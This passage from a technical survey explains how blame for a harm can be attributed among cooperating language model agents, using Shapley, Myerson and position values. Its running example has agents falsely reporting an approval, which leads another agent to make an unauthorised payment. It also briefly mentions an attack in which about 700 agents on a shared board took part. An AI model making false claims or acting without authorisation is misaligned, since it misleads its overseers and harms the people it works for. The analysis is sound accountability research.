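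The degree of responsibility avoids the misleading zeros. Repeating the claim still lowers the degree of each copy, but the instruction's degree stays at 1. For dividing a cost, the Shapley value is the only one of the three measures whose shares always add up to the full amount. For deciding which messages to examine more closely, the degree of responsibility seems safer, because it doesn't lower one message's number just to keep the total fixed. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, also cites evidence that the degree of responsibility matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

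The definition assumes that the equations and the relevant facts are known, including how chance events turned out. When they are not known, an investigator can average over the possibilities. Suppose each claim has an independent 80% chance of convincing Coordinator. Both would convince it in 64% of cases, only Scout's in 16% and only Archivist's in 16%. Given that the payment happened, Scout's expected degree is (0.64 × 1/2 + 0.16 × 1)/0.96 = 1/2. For a real language model, nobody can observe whether a second claim would have been convincing on its own with the same luck, so the average depends on an assumption about this.

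Chockler and Halpern define the *degree of blame* separately, as the expected degree of responsibility given what the agent believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and none knows which one of them has the only live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Suppose that Scout had good reason to be 95% sure of the approval and expected Archivist to report one too. Scout's degree of blame for an unauthorised payment would be 0.05 × 1/2 = 0.025. Chockler and Halpern note that a court may care more about what someone should have known than about what they believed. Their definition also leaves out intentions and available alternatives, which a moral judgement would need.

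### When agents respond to one another

These definitions have problems when agents react to earlier actions over a long run. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, study agents that act repeatedly and each see only part of the situation. They add two requirements.

The first concerns what an agent knew when it acted. Suppose Archivist stays silent if Scout reports an approval, but makes the same false claim if Scout doesn't. To prevent the payment, the investigator must withhold Scout's claim and keep Archivist silent. A simple but-for test would count Archivist's actual silence as part of the cause, which makes little sense. Triantafyllou and colleagues allow an action to be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined run. Archivist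 would have had different information, so its silence becomes part of the contingency, and only Scout's claim is the cause.

They also require that the cause and the contingency together contain nothing unnecessary. In their example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who sees this poisons the wine instead. Halpern's 2015 definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death, because the victim would have lived if the antidote had been in the wine and the assassin had still poisoned it. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water instead. Under the new definition, only the poisoning is a cause, because changing it alone would have saved the victim.

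Triantafyllou and colleagues also change the degree of responsibility. Suppose Scout would have sent its false claim again if the first message had been withheld, as models often do when an idea is removed. Under a version of Chockler and Halpern's rule, the extra change needed to stop Scout would reduce its degree from 1 to 1/2. Triantafyllou and colleagues don't count changes to an agent's own further actions, so the repeated claim would not lower Scout's degree. They also average over many possible causes and contingencies instead of using only the one that gives the highest degree. The weights in this average can be chosen freely, and the degrees still need not add up to 1.

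One test of the definitions used a card game in which two teams of two players bid for prizes. For each of five deck sizes, the test took 50 games that one team had failed to win and included a search for every set of up to four changed actions that would have let it win. With six cards per player, the team took 12 actions per game. In at least half of those games, Halpern's definition counted as causes two or more actions that the information requirement places in the contingency. Correcting these violations shifted the two players' degrees by a combined maximum of 0.50 to 1.12, depending on the method. These are the largest shifts, not typical ones, but they show that a technical choice in the definition can change who appears most responsible.

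Checking every set of changes quickly becomes impractical. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many paths and returns more often to the promising ones. On each path, the search picks a time, an agent and a different action, then either stops or adds another change. Once a set of changes prevents the outcome, the search skips larger sets that contain it, because they can't be minimal.

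In a ten-card version of Euchre, the search found the exact degrees within 420,000 simulated steps, compared with more than 10 billion for some exhaustive searches. But when the researchers hid the outcomes of the chance events and averaged over ten guesses, the search often could not find the exact degrees even with more computation. In the games they tested this way, the largest error was at most 0.25 in more than three quarters of the searches.

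The problem is harder with language model agents because they can write an almost unlimited number of messages, while the card players followed known rules and had only a few legal cards to choose from. Re-runs may also cost more than simulated card games, since each step may require a paid model call. The information requirement is still useful without the search. Before counting a later message as a cause, an investigator can check whether its sender would have seen the same inputs.

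### From a team's reward to a message's reward

Researchers have also used Shapley values to train agents. An early example is *Efficient Multi-Agent Communication via Shapley Message Value* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2022), in which the agents are small neural networks that exchange lists of numbers, not text. For each recipient, the method treats the other agents' messages as a coalition. The coalition's value is how much those messages improve the recipient's next action, as estimated by another network. Each agent then learns to predict which teammates' messages have positive Shapley values and requests only those.

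In one test of Xue and colleagues' method, four listeners had to find their partners on a grid, using directions from four speakers. Each listener needed only its partner's message, and the method beat the alternatives, including one in which every listener heard every speaker. Xue and colleagues dropped messages at random during training, so the agents learned to act when some were missing. Most language model agents haven't practiced this with their particular team, so a coalition's value may be low partly because the missing messages confuse them.

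*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to pass a reward from a team of language models to its agents and then to their messages. The method treats successes and failures differently. After a success, scored up to 1, it calculates each agent's Shapley value. To find a coalition's value, it replays the recorded run until the first turn of an agent outside the coalition. From there, the coalition's agents write new messages, while the others do nothing or follow a fixed baseline.

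A judge, which may be a language model, then labels each of an agent's messages +1 if it furthers that agent's overall contribution, −1 if it works against it, and 0 if it does neither. If φ is the agent's Shapley value, *n* its number of messages, *s* a message's label and *s̄* the agent's average label, the message gets

φ × [1/*n* + λ(*s* − *s̄*)],

where λ sets how strongly the labels count, up to 1/2. Suppose that an agent has a Shapley value of 0.6 and three messages labelled +1, 0 and −1. With λ = 0.25, they get 0.35, 0.20 and 0.05. These always add up to the agent's value, whatever the labels, so the correct total is no evidence that the division is right. The Shapley calculation tests agents, but the division among messages relies on the judge's opinion.

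Dividing credit among agents first avoids the problem of repeated messages, because sending a claim twice does not create another player. Yang, Mallick and colleagues also maintain that duplicating another agent's work earns almost no credit. The payment example contradicts this if we suppose the approval was real and the payment succeeded. When only Scout makes the claim, the claim and the instruction get 1/2 each. When Archivist repeats the claim, Scout's share falls to 1/6 and Archivist also gets 1/6. A duplicate can therefore get as much credit as the original and reduce the original's share.

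When the system fails and scores 0, they search for the first error instead of computing Shapley values, arguing that shares that add up to zero offer little guidance. This is reasonable if the score would also have been 0 without the agents, as with a problem nobody solved. It is less convincing for a harm such as an unauthorised payment, which would not have happened without any messages. The whole outcome can then be divided among the messages, as in the calculations above.

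A judge finds the first error by binary search, checking whether the run was still on track after a given message and halving the remaining range each time. For 64 messages, this takes about six checks. The judge then looks at later messages separately, so that attempts to repair the error can get credit. But the search is reliable only if the verdict changes once. If one agent repairs the run and another derails it again, the search may miss the first error. In the payment run, it would probably select whichever false claim came first, although correcting that claim alone would not have prevented the payment.

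Yang, Mallick and colleagues prove that the rewards are bounded and have the correct total, but they report no experiments, so it is unknown whether the message rewards match the messages' effects or improve training. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) tests a related method called SHARP, which combines a reward for the team's result, a Shapley-based reward for each agent, and a reward for steps that ran correctly. Across four benchmarks, SHARP improved on single-agent methods by an average of 23.66% and on multi-agent methods by an average of 14.05%. These gains were measured with all three rewards combined, and SHARP assigns credit to agents rather than single messages.

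## Taking the communication network into account: Myerson and position values

The coalitions in the last section were mostly sets of messages. When the players are agents, a coalition may contain agents who cannot reach one another, and the investigator has to decide what such a coalition is worth.

Let the players be the four agents in the payment run. Suppose for now that Executor would pay on a false claim from any agent able to reach it. A coalition then causes the payment if it contains Executor and at least one of Scout and Archivist. The Shapley values are 2/3 for Executor, 1/6 each for Scout and Archivist, and 0 for Coordinator. Executor now gets a share because its decision to pay counts, even though it sent no message.

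Coordinator's value of zero is hard to accept, since neither claim could have reached Executor without Coordinator. The zero arises because the coalition values treat Scout and Executor as able to cause a payment by themselves, although the two have no link.

### Myerson's graph-restricted game

The game theorist Roger Myerson proposed a correction in 1977, in *Graphs and Cooperation in Games*. It starts by splitting each coalition into connected parts. Two agents are in the same part if they can reach each other along links without passing through anyone outside the coalition. The coalition is then worth the sum of its parts:

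*v*ᵍ(*K*) = Σ *v*(*T*), summed over the connected parts *T* of *K*.

The *Myerson value* is the Shapley value calculated from *v*ᵍ instead of *v*.

On the star with Coordinator in the middle, the coalition of Scout and Executor splits into two single agents, each worth 0. Adding Coordinator connects them into one group worth 1. A payment therefore needs Executor, Coordinator and at least one of the agents with a false claim. Scout completes such a coalition only if it joins after Coordinator and Executor but before Archivist. That happens in 2 of the 24 orders, so Scout gets 1/12. Archivist also gets 1/12, and Coordinator and Executor each get 5/12.

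### Two axioms that fix the shares

Two axioms determine the Myerson value, and *A Characterization of Egalitarian and Proportional Sharing Principles* (2025) restates Myerson's result that no other rule satisfies both:

- *Component efficiency.* Within each connected part of the whole graph, the shares add up to what that part is worth.
- *Fairness.* Adding a link between two agents changes both agents' shares by the same amount.

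These are enough to work out the shares on the star without listing any orders. Without the link between Coordinator and Executor, no connected group can cause a payment, so everyone gets 0. Restoring the link changes Coordinator's and Executor's shares by the same amount, so both must get the same share, *x*.

If we remove Scout's link instead, Archivist, Coordinator and Executor form a chain, and cutting either of its links would prevent the payment. By the same reasoning, the three get 1/3 each, and Scout gets 0. Restoring Scout's link changes Scout's and Coordinator's shares equally, so Scout's share is *x* − 1/3. Archivist's share is the same. The four shares must add up to 1, so 2*x* + 2(*x* − 1/3) = 1, which gives *x* = 5/12.

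The next table adds a direct link between Scout and Executor. Executor can then receive a false claim without Coordinator's help.

| Agent | Shapley, no graph | Myerson, star | Myerson, star with Scout–Executor link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| Archivist | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Coordinator | 0 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| Executor | 2/3 | 5/12 | 7/12 |

Scout and Executor each gain 1/6, as fairness requires. Coordinator loses 1/3 because it is no longer the only route. If Archivist also gets a direct link to Executor, the Myerson values equal the plain Shapley values in the first column.

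Myerson also proved a property called stability, which means that if two separate groups can always achieve at least as much together as apart, a new link never lowers the share of either agent it joins. This gives agents a reason to form links when the shares are money, but when the shares are blame, an extra channel can raise but never lower the blame of the agents at its ends.

### The position value: links as the players

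Meessen proposed an alternative in 1988, and Borm, Owen and Tijs developed it in 1992. They made the links the players. A set of links is worth what the agents can achieve when only those links are open, again adding up the connected parts. Each link gets its Shapley value, and each of the two agents at its ends gets half of that. The result is the *position value*. Shan and Zhang (2016), in *Characterizations of the position value for hypergraph communication situations*, write it in a form that also covers links joining more than two agents:

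π*ᵢ* = Σ φ*ₑ* / |*e*|, summed over the links *e* that include agent *i*.

Here φ*ₑ* is the link's Shapley value and |*e*| is the number of agents it joins.

On the star, a payment needs the Coordinator–Executor link and at least one of the other two. The Coordinator–Executor link gets 2/3, and the links from Scout and Archivist get 1/6 each. Dividing these between their ends gives:

| Agent | Calculation | Position value |
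|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 1/3 + 1/12 + 1/12 | 1/2 |
| Executor | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Scout | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Archivist | 1/12 | 1/12 |

The position value does not satisfy Myerson's fairness axiom. If Scout and Executor get a direct link, Scout's position value rises by 1/4, from 1/12 to 1/3, but Executor's rises by only 1/12, from 1/3 to 5/12. The increases differ because the new link also changes the shares of the other links, and the two agents are at the ends of different ones.

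Slikker showed in 2005 that a different property, balanced link contributions, determines the position value when combined with component efficiency. For every pair of agents, the property requires that the total one agent loses when the other's links are cut one at a time, each restored before the next is cut, equals the total in the other direction. On the original star, cutting Coordinator's three links this way reduces Executor's share by 1/12, 1/12 and 1/3, which add up to 1/2. Cutting Executor's only link reduces Coordinator's share from 1/2 to zero, so the totals match.

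Links correspond more closely to messages than agents do. Each link in the payment run carries one message, and the link shares of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 equal the messages' Shapley values. An investigator who learns that the Coordinator–Executor link has a share of 2/3 knows which exchange to read first, while one who learns only that Coordinator has a share of 1/2 still has to look at everything it received and sent.

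But the position value gives each link only one share, however many messages the link carries. Suppose Coordinator sends Executor fifty messages, of which forty-nine are status updates and one is the instruction to pay. The link still gets 2/3, and the position value doesn't divide that share among the fifty messages. The investigator has to test the messages separately or treat each one as a player.

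Treating a link as one player solves the problem of repetition. If Scout sends the same claim ten times, its link still gets 1/6 and Archivist's share doesn't change. When each copy counted as a separate player, the repetition reduced both agents' shares.

The equal split between a link's two ends is less convincing. Half the share for Scout's link goes to Coordinator, which only received the false claim. An equal split might be reasonable for a conversation, but a message has a known sender. If each sender got the whole share, Coordinator would get 2/3, Scout and Archivist 1/6 each, and Executor nothing. But this would no longer be the position value, and it would ignore Executor's decision to pay.

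The definition also assumes that agents achieve nothing without links. If Executor makes unauthorised payments 5% of the time without hearing from anyone, no link contributed to that 5%. The investigator should subtract this baseline first and report it separately.

### Direction, timing and shared boards

Both values use an undirected graph, so they ignore which way messages travel. If the only channel between Scout and Coordinator ran from Coordinator to Scout, Scout could not have reported anything. But the graph would still connect Scout to Executor, and Scout would still receive 1/12.

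Timing causes a similar problem. If Scout's claim reaches Coordinator after Coordinator has sent its last message to Executor, both links exist, but nothing Scout wrote could have reached Executor through them.

*Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (Tarkowski, Michalak and colleagues, 2018) reviews versions for directed graphs, in which the worth of a coalition depends on the order of its members. One version, proposed by Amer's group in 2007, splits the order wherever an agent has no link to the next one. It adds up the worth of the resulting pieces and credits any increase in the total to the agent that has just joined.

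With arrows from Scout and Archivist to Coordinator, and from Coordinator to Executor, only four of the 24 orders contain an unbroken path from a false claim to Executor. Executor completes all four, so it gets 4/24 = 1/6 and the others get 0, including the agents that introduced the false claims. The shares no longer add up to the whole harm. Reversing the arrows gives Scout and Archivist 1/12 each and Executor nothing. Amer's group wanted to measure how easily others can reach an agent, which differs from measuring who contributed to a harm.

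Del Pozo's group proposed a family of rules with an adjustable setting, which ranges from giving all the credit to the last agent on a path to sharing it equally among all the agents on the path. As Tarkowski and colleagues point out, no setting favours the first agent unless the analyst reverses the arrows. Someone investigating a false claim may well want to give the first agent more weight, because that agent introduced the claim.

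A shared board raises another problem because one post can reach many agents. Myerson's *Conference Structures and Fair Allocation Rules* generalises the 1977 rule to *conferences*, sets of two or more players who meet together. A conference is a link that can have more than two ends, and a graph with such links is a *hypergraph*. Fairness then requires that adding a conference change all its members' shares by the same amount.

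In Myerson's model, a conference takes place only if all its members are present. This suits a meeting better than a shared board, which real agents can still read when one of its users is absent. Suppose Scout, Archivist and Coordinator share a board, and Coordinator has a separate link to Executor. A coalition without Archivist loses the board, so Scout's claim cannot reach Coordinator. Only the full team can then cause the payment, and each agent gets 1/4. This equal split does not reflect the fact that either Scout's or Archivist's claim was enough.

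Equal changes can also be implausible on a large message board. If an investigator of the Hugging Face attack treated the agents' board as one conference, opening it would have to change the shares of all 1,200 or so agents equally, although only about 700 joined the attack. It is usually better to draw a separate link from each post's author to each agent that read it. These links also record the direction of each post, which is useful if the investigator's method can use it.

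### Permitted links or used ones

The graph can show the channels that agents were allowed to use or the ones they used. In the table above, the Scout–Executor link is not tied to any message. If Scout was allowed to write to Executor but never did, the same messages give Scout 1/4 and Coordinator 1/12 with a graph of permitted channels, but Scout 1/12 and Coordinator 5/12 with a graph of used channels.

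A designer who wants to know how exposed a system is should probably build the graph from the permitted channels, because an agent could use any of them next time. Someone explaining a particular payment has more reason to build it from the channels that carried messages. But that second graph may become wrong once the investigator intervenes. With Coordinator switched off, Scout might write to Executor directly for the first time. If the re-run allows this, the investigator should record the new message and not assume that Scout and Executor could not communicate.

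The choice of graph can also make the Myerson and Shapley values equal. This happens when every agent can write to every other, because every coalition is then connected and *v*ᵍ is the same as *v*. Lu and colleagues applied the Myerson value to teams with four designs, ignoring the direction of links. They used a complete graph for teams in which all the agents could write to one another, with or without an orchestrator. They also used one for agents that didn't communicate at all, so that the Myerson value would reduce to the Shapley value. The two values could differ only in the star-shaped teams, so their agreement in the other three designs is not evidence that the network doesn't matter.

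### When re-runs already contain the network

The calculations so far relied on an assumption about what the agents would do if they could communicate. An investigator who can re-run the system doesn't need that assumption, because they can measure each coalition's value directly from the re-runs.

In the original payment example, Executor pays only if Coordinator tells it to, so no re-run without Coordinator ends in a payment. The ordinary Shapley values of these results are 5/12 each for Coordinator and Executor, and 1/12 each for Scout and Archivist. These equal the Myerson values on the star, although the calculation did not use a graph, because removing Coordinator had already disconnected the other agents in the re-runs.

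The Myerson value equals the Shapley value whenever each coalition is worth the sum of its connected parts. Myerson's restriction replaces *v*(*K*) with that sum, so in this case it changes nothing. Jackson (2003), in *Allocation Rules for Network Games*, calls such values *component additive*. Measured coalition values have this property if groups with no path between them cannot affect each other and the score for the whole system is the sum of the groups' scores. The investigator can then use ordinary Shapley values.

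When the values are not component additive, applying the restriction to them can be harmful:

- *Either group is enough.* Suppose two unconnected agents each have an independent 80% chance of making the same unauthorised payment, and the outcome score is 1 if at least one does. Together they have a 96% chance. The Myerson value gives each agent 0.80, which adds up to 1.60. The Shapley value gives each 0.48.
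- *Only both groups together cause the harm.* Suppose two unconnected teams each make one of the €6,000 payments that bankrupted the company in the earlier example. Neither payment is enough alone, so every agent has a Myerson value of 0. *A Characterization of Egalitarian and Proportional Sharing Principles* describes a remedy by van den Brink's group, which divides the unallocated amount equally among all the players. That gives the correct total, but an agent that had nothing to do with either payment would get as much of the remainder as the agents that made them.
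- *The graph is missing a channel.* Suppose Scout writes its false approval into the order database and Executor reads it there. A re-run with only these two agents ends in a payment, although the graph shows no link between them. The restriction would replace this measured result with 0 and hide the channel.

It is therefore useful to compare the measured value of a disconnected coalition with the sum of the measured values of its connected parts. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, either the scores don't add up across groups or the agents can influence one another in ways the graph doesn't show.

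Coalition values can reflect much of the network, as they do for the trading team in *HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Three analysts read market data, three other agents turn the analysts' reports into optimistic, pessimistic or neutral outlooks, and a trader uses the outlooks to decide what to buy or sell. A coalition can reach a decision only if it contains the trader, at least one outlook agent and at least one analyst. Only 49 of the 128 possible coalitions meet this condition, and *HiveMind* gives the others a value of 0 before calculating ordinary Shapley values.

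Even if all 49 coalitions that can run performed equally well, these zeros would give the trader 9/14 of the credit and each of the other six agents 5/84, or about 6%. Lu and colleagues warn that giving a value of 0 to teams that cannot run may confuse an agent's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system running. The warning matters less when the outcome score is a harm such as an unauthorised payment, because a team that cannot run makes no payment. But the trader's share is still a poor measure of how good its decisions were.

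The investigator can also use re-runs to measure a loss that Myerson's rule leaves out. Under that rule, a connected coalition achieves its full worth however many agents a message passes through. Jackson objects that three players are then worth the same in a line as in a triangle, even if links are costly or shorter paths are better. Among language model agents, a claim may lose a qualification each time an agent summarises it. Jackson and Wolinsky's network games, introduced in 1996, allow for such losses by assigning a value directly to each set of links. The investigator can measure that value by running the system with only those links open, and use the results to calculate the links' Shapley values.

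### Restricting the agents that change

Unusually, Lu and colleagues apply the restriction to coalitions of the agents they remove or alter, while the rest of the team stays as it was. This choice changes only the sign of ordinary Shapley values, but it can change the agents' shares under Myerson values.

In the payment run, removing both Scout and Archivist prevents the payment, but removing either one alone does not. Since the two have no link, the restriction replaces the effect of removing both with the sum of their separate effects, 0 + 0. Ignoring the sign, Coordinator and Executor then get shares of 1/2 each, while Scout and Archivist get the same misleading zeros as in the leave-one-out test.

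When a system has a nonzero score before any intervention, Lu and colleagues subtract that score from the value of each connected part of a coalition, because a coalition with three parts would otherwise count it three times. This subtraction is necessary but does not restore the joint effect of two redundant agents. An investigator who wants a Myerson value for a harm should normally apply the restriction to the agents that remain active.

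### Should a relay share the blame?

Taking the star graph into account raises Coordinator's share from 0 to 5/12, although it had no false claim of its own. Gómez's group proposed in 2003 that the difference between an agent's Myerson and Shapley values could measure what the agent gains from its position. In the payment run, this difference is +5/12 for Coordinator, −1/4 for Executor, and −1/12 each for Scout and Archivist. Reporting the difference separately shows how much of Coordinator's share comes from the network, but only if the Shapley values ignore the network. With values from re-runs, both rules may give Coordinator 5/12, and the difference would be zero.

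Rewarding a player for its position in the network makes sense in a negotiation, because an intermediary that can block a deal can demand a share of the profit. *Bargaining in Networks and the Myerson Value* describes a bargaining procedure that leads to the Myerson value on networks without loops, as long as players always add more to larger coalitions. But nobody bargained for a share of the unauthorised payment. The condition on coalitions also fails, because Scout's claim adds nothing when Archivist's is already present.

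*GStarX* (2022), which explains the predictions of neural networks that process graphs, rejects the fairness axiom as possibly unrealistic for explanations and uses a different value. The objection also applies here, because there is no obvious reason why a new channel between Scout and Executor should change their contributions to a harm by exactly the same amount.

Rewarding relays can also dilute the blame for the original error. Tang and Ogaku (2025), in *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games*, use the Myerson value to study how social ties affect the way people speak. They show that when a network has no loops, the value of connecting two players is split equally among everyone on the path between them. Suppose only Scout has a false claim and it reaches Executor through a chain of agents that forward it word for word:

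| Agents forwarding the claim | Scout's Myerson value | All forwarding agents together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| 8 | 1/10 | 4/5 |

Scout does the same thing in every row. If a company were charged according to its agents' shares, it could reduce the charge for Scout by sending the claim through more agents, as long as someone else owned them.

The position value can favour relays even more than the Myerson value does. In an example from Shan and Zhang, three players create all the value but can only communicate through three relays, who meet in a conference. The Myerson value gives all six players 1/6 each, while the position value gives each relay 5/24 and each player who creates the value 1/8.

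Jackson also criticizes the Myerson value for ignoring whether somebody else could have been the intermediary. In one of Jackson's examples, three players form a line and the one in the middle gets 2/3. The middle player gets this share both when no link works without it and when a link between any two players would have produced the same value. Jackson thinks all three should get equal shares in the second case. Similarly, Coordinator's 5/12 does not depend on whether the designers could have given its job to another agent.

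There is still a good argument for giving Coordinator a share. Unlike a network cable, Coordinator read the claims, wrote its own instruction and could have checked the order first. Jiang and colleagues distinguish agents by tracing content through the recorded run, drawing an arrow from each piece of information an agent used to the piece it produced. In their example, one agent supplies a key fact, a second rewrites it, and a third writes the answer directly from the original. The first and third each get half the credit, and the second gets none. By this method, Coordinator would keep its 5/12, because Executor acted on the instruction and not on the claims themselves.

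The choice of intervention can also help to separate an agent's position from its behaviour. When Lu and colleagues removed agents from teams with an orchestrator on a planning task, the attribution was concentrated on a few agents. It was spread more evenly when they replaced the agents' models but kept their roles and links. Removing Coordinator tests whether the team needs an agent in that position, whereas replacing its model tests how much depends on which model fills it.

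For a single payment, an investigator could replace Coordinator with a program that forwards each claim to Executor word for word, under the original sender's name. Suppose Executor pays in 90% of re-runs with Coordinator. If it also pays in 90% of re-runs with the program, what Coordinator wrote did not make the payment more likely than forwarding would have. If the rate falls to 30%, Executor was probably relying on Coordinator's wording or apparent authority.

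To find out how much a missed check mattered, the investigator can replace Coordinator with an agent that looks up each approval before passing it on. If payments then fall to 5%, checking would have prevented most of them. The result depends on how thorough the replacement is, so the investigator should state exactly what it was told to check and why Coordinator could have been expected to do the same.

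## What the calculation costs and whether the rules disagree in practice

The payment run has three messages and eight coalitions, few enough to check by hand. Each additional message doubles the number of coalitions. Computing exact Shapley values for 10 messages requires evaluating 2¹⁰ = 1,024 coalitions, or 20,480 runs at 20 runs per coalition. With 30 messages there are more than a billion coalitions. A leave-one-out test of 10 messages requires only 11 coalitions (the full set and the ten that lack one message), or 220 runs.

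A re-run starts from the first message that the investigator removes, so a run that removes only late messages takes little computation. The position value can take even more computation than the Shapley value because its players are links. Ten agents that can all write to one another have 45 links, which form 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, subsets.

### What the network saves

The Myerson value treats a disconnected coalition as worth the sum of its connected parts, so the investigator only has to measure the connected ones. Their number depends on the shape of the graph.

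| Graph | Connected coalitions of *n* agents | 10 agents | 30 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | *n*(*n* + 1)/2 | 55 | 465 |
| Star | 2ⁿ⁻¹ + *n* − 1 | 521 | 536,870,941 |
| Complete graph | 2ⁿ − 1 | 1,023 | 1,073,741,823 |

On a chain, a connected coalition is an unbroken stretch of agents, so its two ends determine it. On a star, every coalition that includes the centre is connected, and the only other connected coalitions are single agents. Evaluating only connected coalitions therefore eliminates nearly all coalitions on a long chain, about half on a star and none on a complete graph, where every coalition is connected.

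*Algorithms for the Shapley and Myerson Values in Graph-restricted Games*, a 2014 paper by Skibski, Michalak and colleagues, gives a method that visits each connected coalition once. According to a review by Tarkowski and colleagues, the method starts from one agent and considers its neighbours in turn. For each neighbour, it follows one branch in which the neighbour joins the coalition and another in which it can never join. The running time grows with the number of connected coalitions times the number of links.

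During the search, the program adds each coalition's value to its members' shares and subtracts it from its neighbours' shares. If a coalition has *k* members and *b* neighbours, the weights are

members: (*k* − 1)! *b*! / (*k* + *b*)!  neighbours: *k*! (*b* − 1)! / (*k* + *b*)!

On the payment star, three connected coalitions cause a payment. Scout gets 1/12 from its coalition with Coordinator and Executor, and 1/4 from the full team. It loses 1/4 for the coalition of Archivist, Coordinator and Executor, which it neighbours. Scout's total is 1/12, as before.

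The method saves work by assuming what disconnected coalitions would do, so it cannot reveal a harm that two unconnected teams cause only together.

*Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (Szczepański, 2015) proves that counting the connected coalitions in a network is #P-complete. A method that did this quickly for large networks could be used to quickly count the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check individually, and computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. The dissertation also proves that computing Shapley values is at least as hard (#P-hard) in *connectivity games*, where only connected coalitions have nonzero value. The proof adds an agent with no links. This agent disconnects every connected coalition it joins, so its Shapley value is a weighted count of those coalitions.

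These results describe the worst case, and the calculation is fast for some large networks. *Efficiently Computing the Shapley Value of Connectivity Games in Low-Treewidth Graphs* (van der Zanden, Bodlaender and Hamers, 2022) reports taking a couple of seconds to compute exact Shapley values for a network of 69 people involved in the September 11 attacks. The method works well when a graph has low *treewidth*, a measure of how far it departs from a tree. A star has a treewidth of 1, although it has more than 2ⁿ⁻¹ connected coalitions.

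This speed depends on having a formula that gives every coalition's value. An investigator who measures the values by re-running agents has no such formula, and low treewidth doesn't reduce the number of values to measure. The investigator could write down a rule, such as "a payment follows the instruction and at least one claim", and check it on a sample of coalitions. The calculation would then be fast, but the shares would be only as accurate as the rule.

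### Sampling random orders

Investigators usually avoid measuring every coalition by sampling the orders in which messages could join. They draw an order at random, measure the coalition's value just before and after the message being scored joins, and record the difference. The average difference over many orders estimates that message's Shapley value.

Tarkowski, Matejczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Monte Carlo Techniques for Approximating the Myerson Value*, use Hoeffding's bound to find how many orders are enough:

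*m* ≥ ln(2/δ) × *r*² / (2ε²)

Here *m* is the number of orders, ε is the largest acceptable error, δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it, and *r* is the difference between the largest and smallest possible contributions. Estimating one message's contribution to within 0.05 with 95% confidence requires 738 orders if contributions lie between 0 and 1. If a message can also prevent harm, contributions lie between −1 and 1, and the estimate requires 2,952 orders.

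These numbers are calculated as if each coalition's exact value were known. With agents that behave randomly, the investigator can run each coalition once and use the outcome, 0 or 1. The difference between two such runs still has the right average, but it can be −1 by chance even if the message never prevents harm. The larger number therefore applies, so one message requires 5,904 runs, whether the trace contains 10 messages or 100.

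Hoeffding's bound holds for any distribution, so it usually requires more orders than necessary. If the two outcomes were independent coin flips, the ordinary 95% margin would fall to 0.05 after about 770 orders. The investigator can run a small first batch to estimate how variable the differences are, then use that estimate to set the size of the main batch.

Contributions can have a much wider range under the Myerson value. In an example from Tarkowski and colleagues, a coalition of *k* agents is worth *k*². With five agents and no graph, no agent can contribute more than 25 − 16 = 9. On a star, removing the centre disconnects the four outer agents, which are then worth 1 each, so the centre contributes 25 − 4 = 21. A cautious range is the number of agents multiplied by the largest coalition value. For ten agents and outcome scores up to 1, using this range raises the number of orders needed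 from 738 to 73,778.

Tarkowski and colleagues compared three sampling methods on networks of 15 agents, which are small enough to calculate the exact answer and check the estimates against it. The first method sampled orders of agents. The second, a hybrid, calculated contributions to the smallest and largest coalitions exactly and sampled the rest. The third sampled coalitions and used only the connected ones. The hybrid was the most accurate, and the third method was much less accurate than the others even with the same computing time.

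The hybrid is easy to adapt to messages. With 10 messages, a given message joins first or last in a fifth of all orders, but these orders involve only two distinct contributions, so it makes sense to measure both carefully. The contribution from joining last is the leave-one-out effect, which the investigator may already have measured. But the test used games with fixed values, so it doesn't show how the three methods compare when each value is noisy.

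The same paper later gives formulas with a cube root, which seem to divide by the number of samples twice. They would reduce the number of orders needed from 738 to 10. An average of ten contributions, each 0 or 1, can't guarantee an error below 0.05, so the formula above is safer.

### Why a correct total can mislead

A Shapley value calculation uses most coalition values several times. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, examine this calculation when each value comes from a language model whose answers vary. They divide credit among parts of a single prompt, such as the symptoms in a medical question, and score each coalition by how closely the model's answer resembles its answer to the full prompt.

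When the program adds up all the shares, each intermediate coalition value appears with both a plus and a minus sign and should cancel. If the program queries the model again each time, the two answers may differ, and then the values don't cancel and the shares no longer add up to the whole. Storing the first result for each coalition and reusing it (*caching*) restores the axioms exactly and reduces the number of evaluations for 10 features from 10,240 to 1,024.

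But caching doesn't make the stored result more accurate. Suppose a payment follows the full set of messages in 60% of runs and never follows the empty set. The true shares add up to 0.6, but with one cached run per coalition, the estimated shares will add up to exactly 1 in 60% of analyses and exactly 0 in the rest. Naudot and colleagues warn that cached results can make a model look "less stochastic" than it is. The null player axiom also gives little protection, because a status report that has no effect on the payment gets a share of exactly zero only if the runs with and without it happen to have the same outcomes.

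Running each coalition many times and caching the averages is better, but some noise remains. If every coalition leads to harm half the time, 20 runs for each of the 1,024 coalitions leave a 95% margin of error of about 0.05 on each message's share.

Naudot and colleagues also test a *sliding window*, which needs fewer evaluations because it calculates Shapley values for a few neighbouring features at a time and keeps all the others active. With 10 features and a window of three, this takes at most 64 evaluations. When applied to messages, the method can miss the effect of a repeated claim. If Scout and Archivist make the same claim ten messages apart, no window of three contains both claims, so one is always active when the program removes the other, and both get zero, as in a leave-one-out test.

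### Do the rules rank agents differently?

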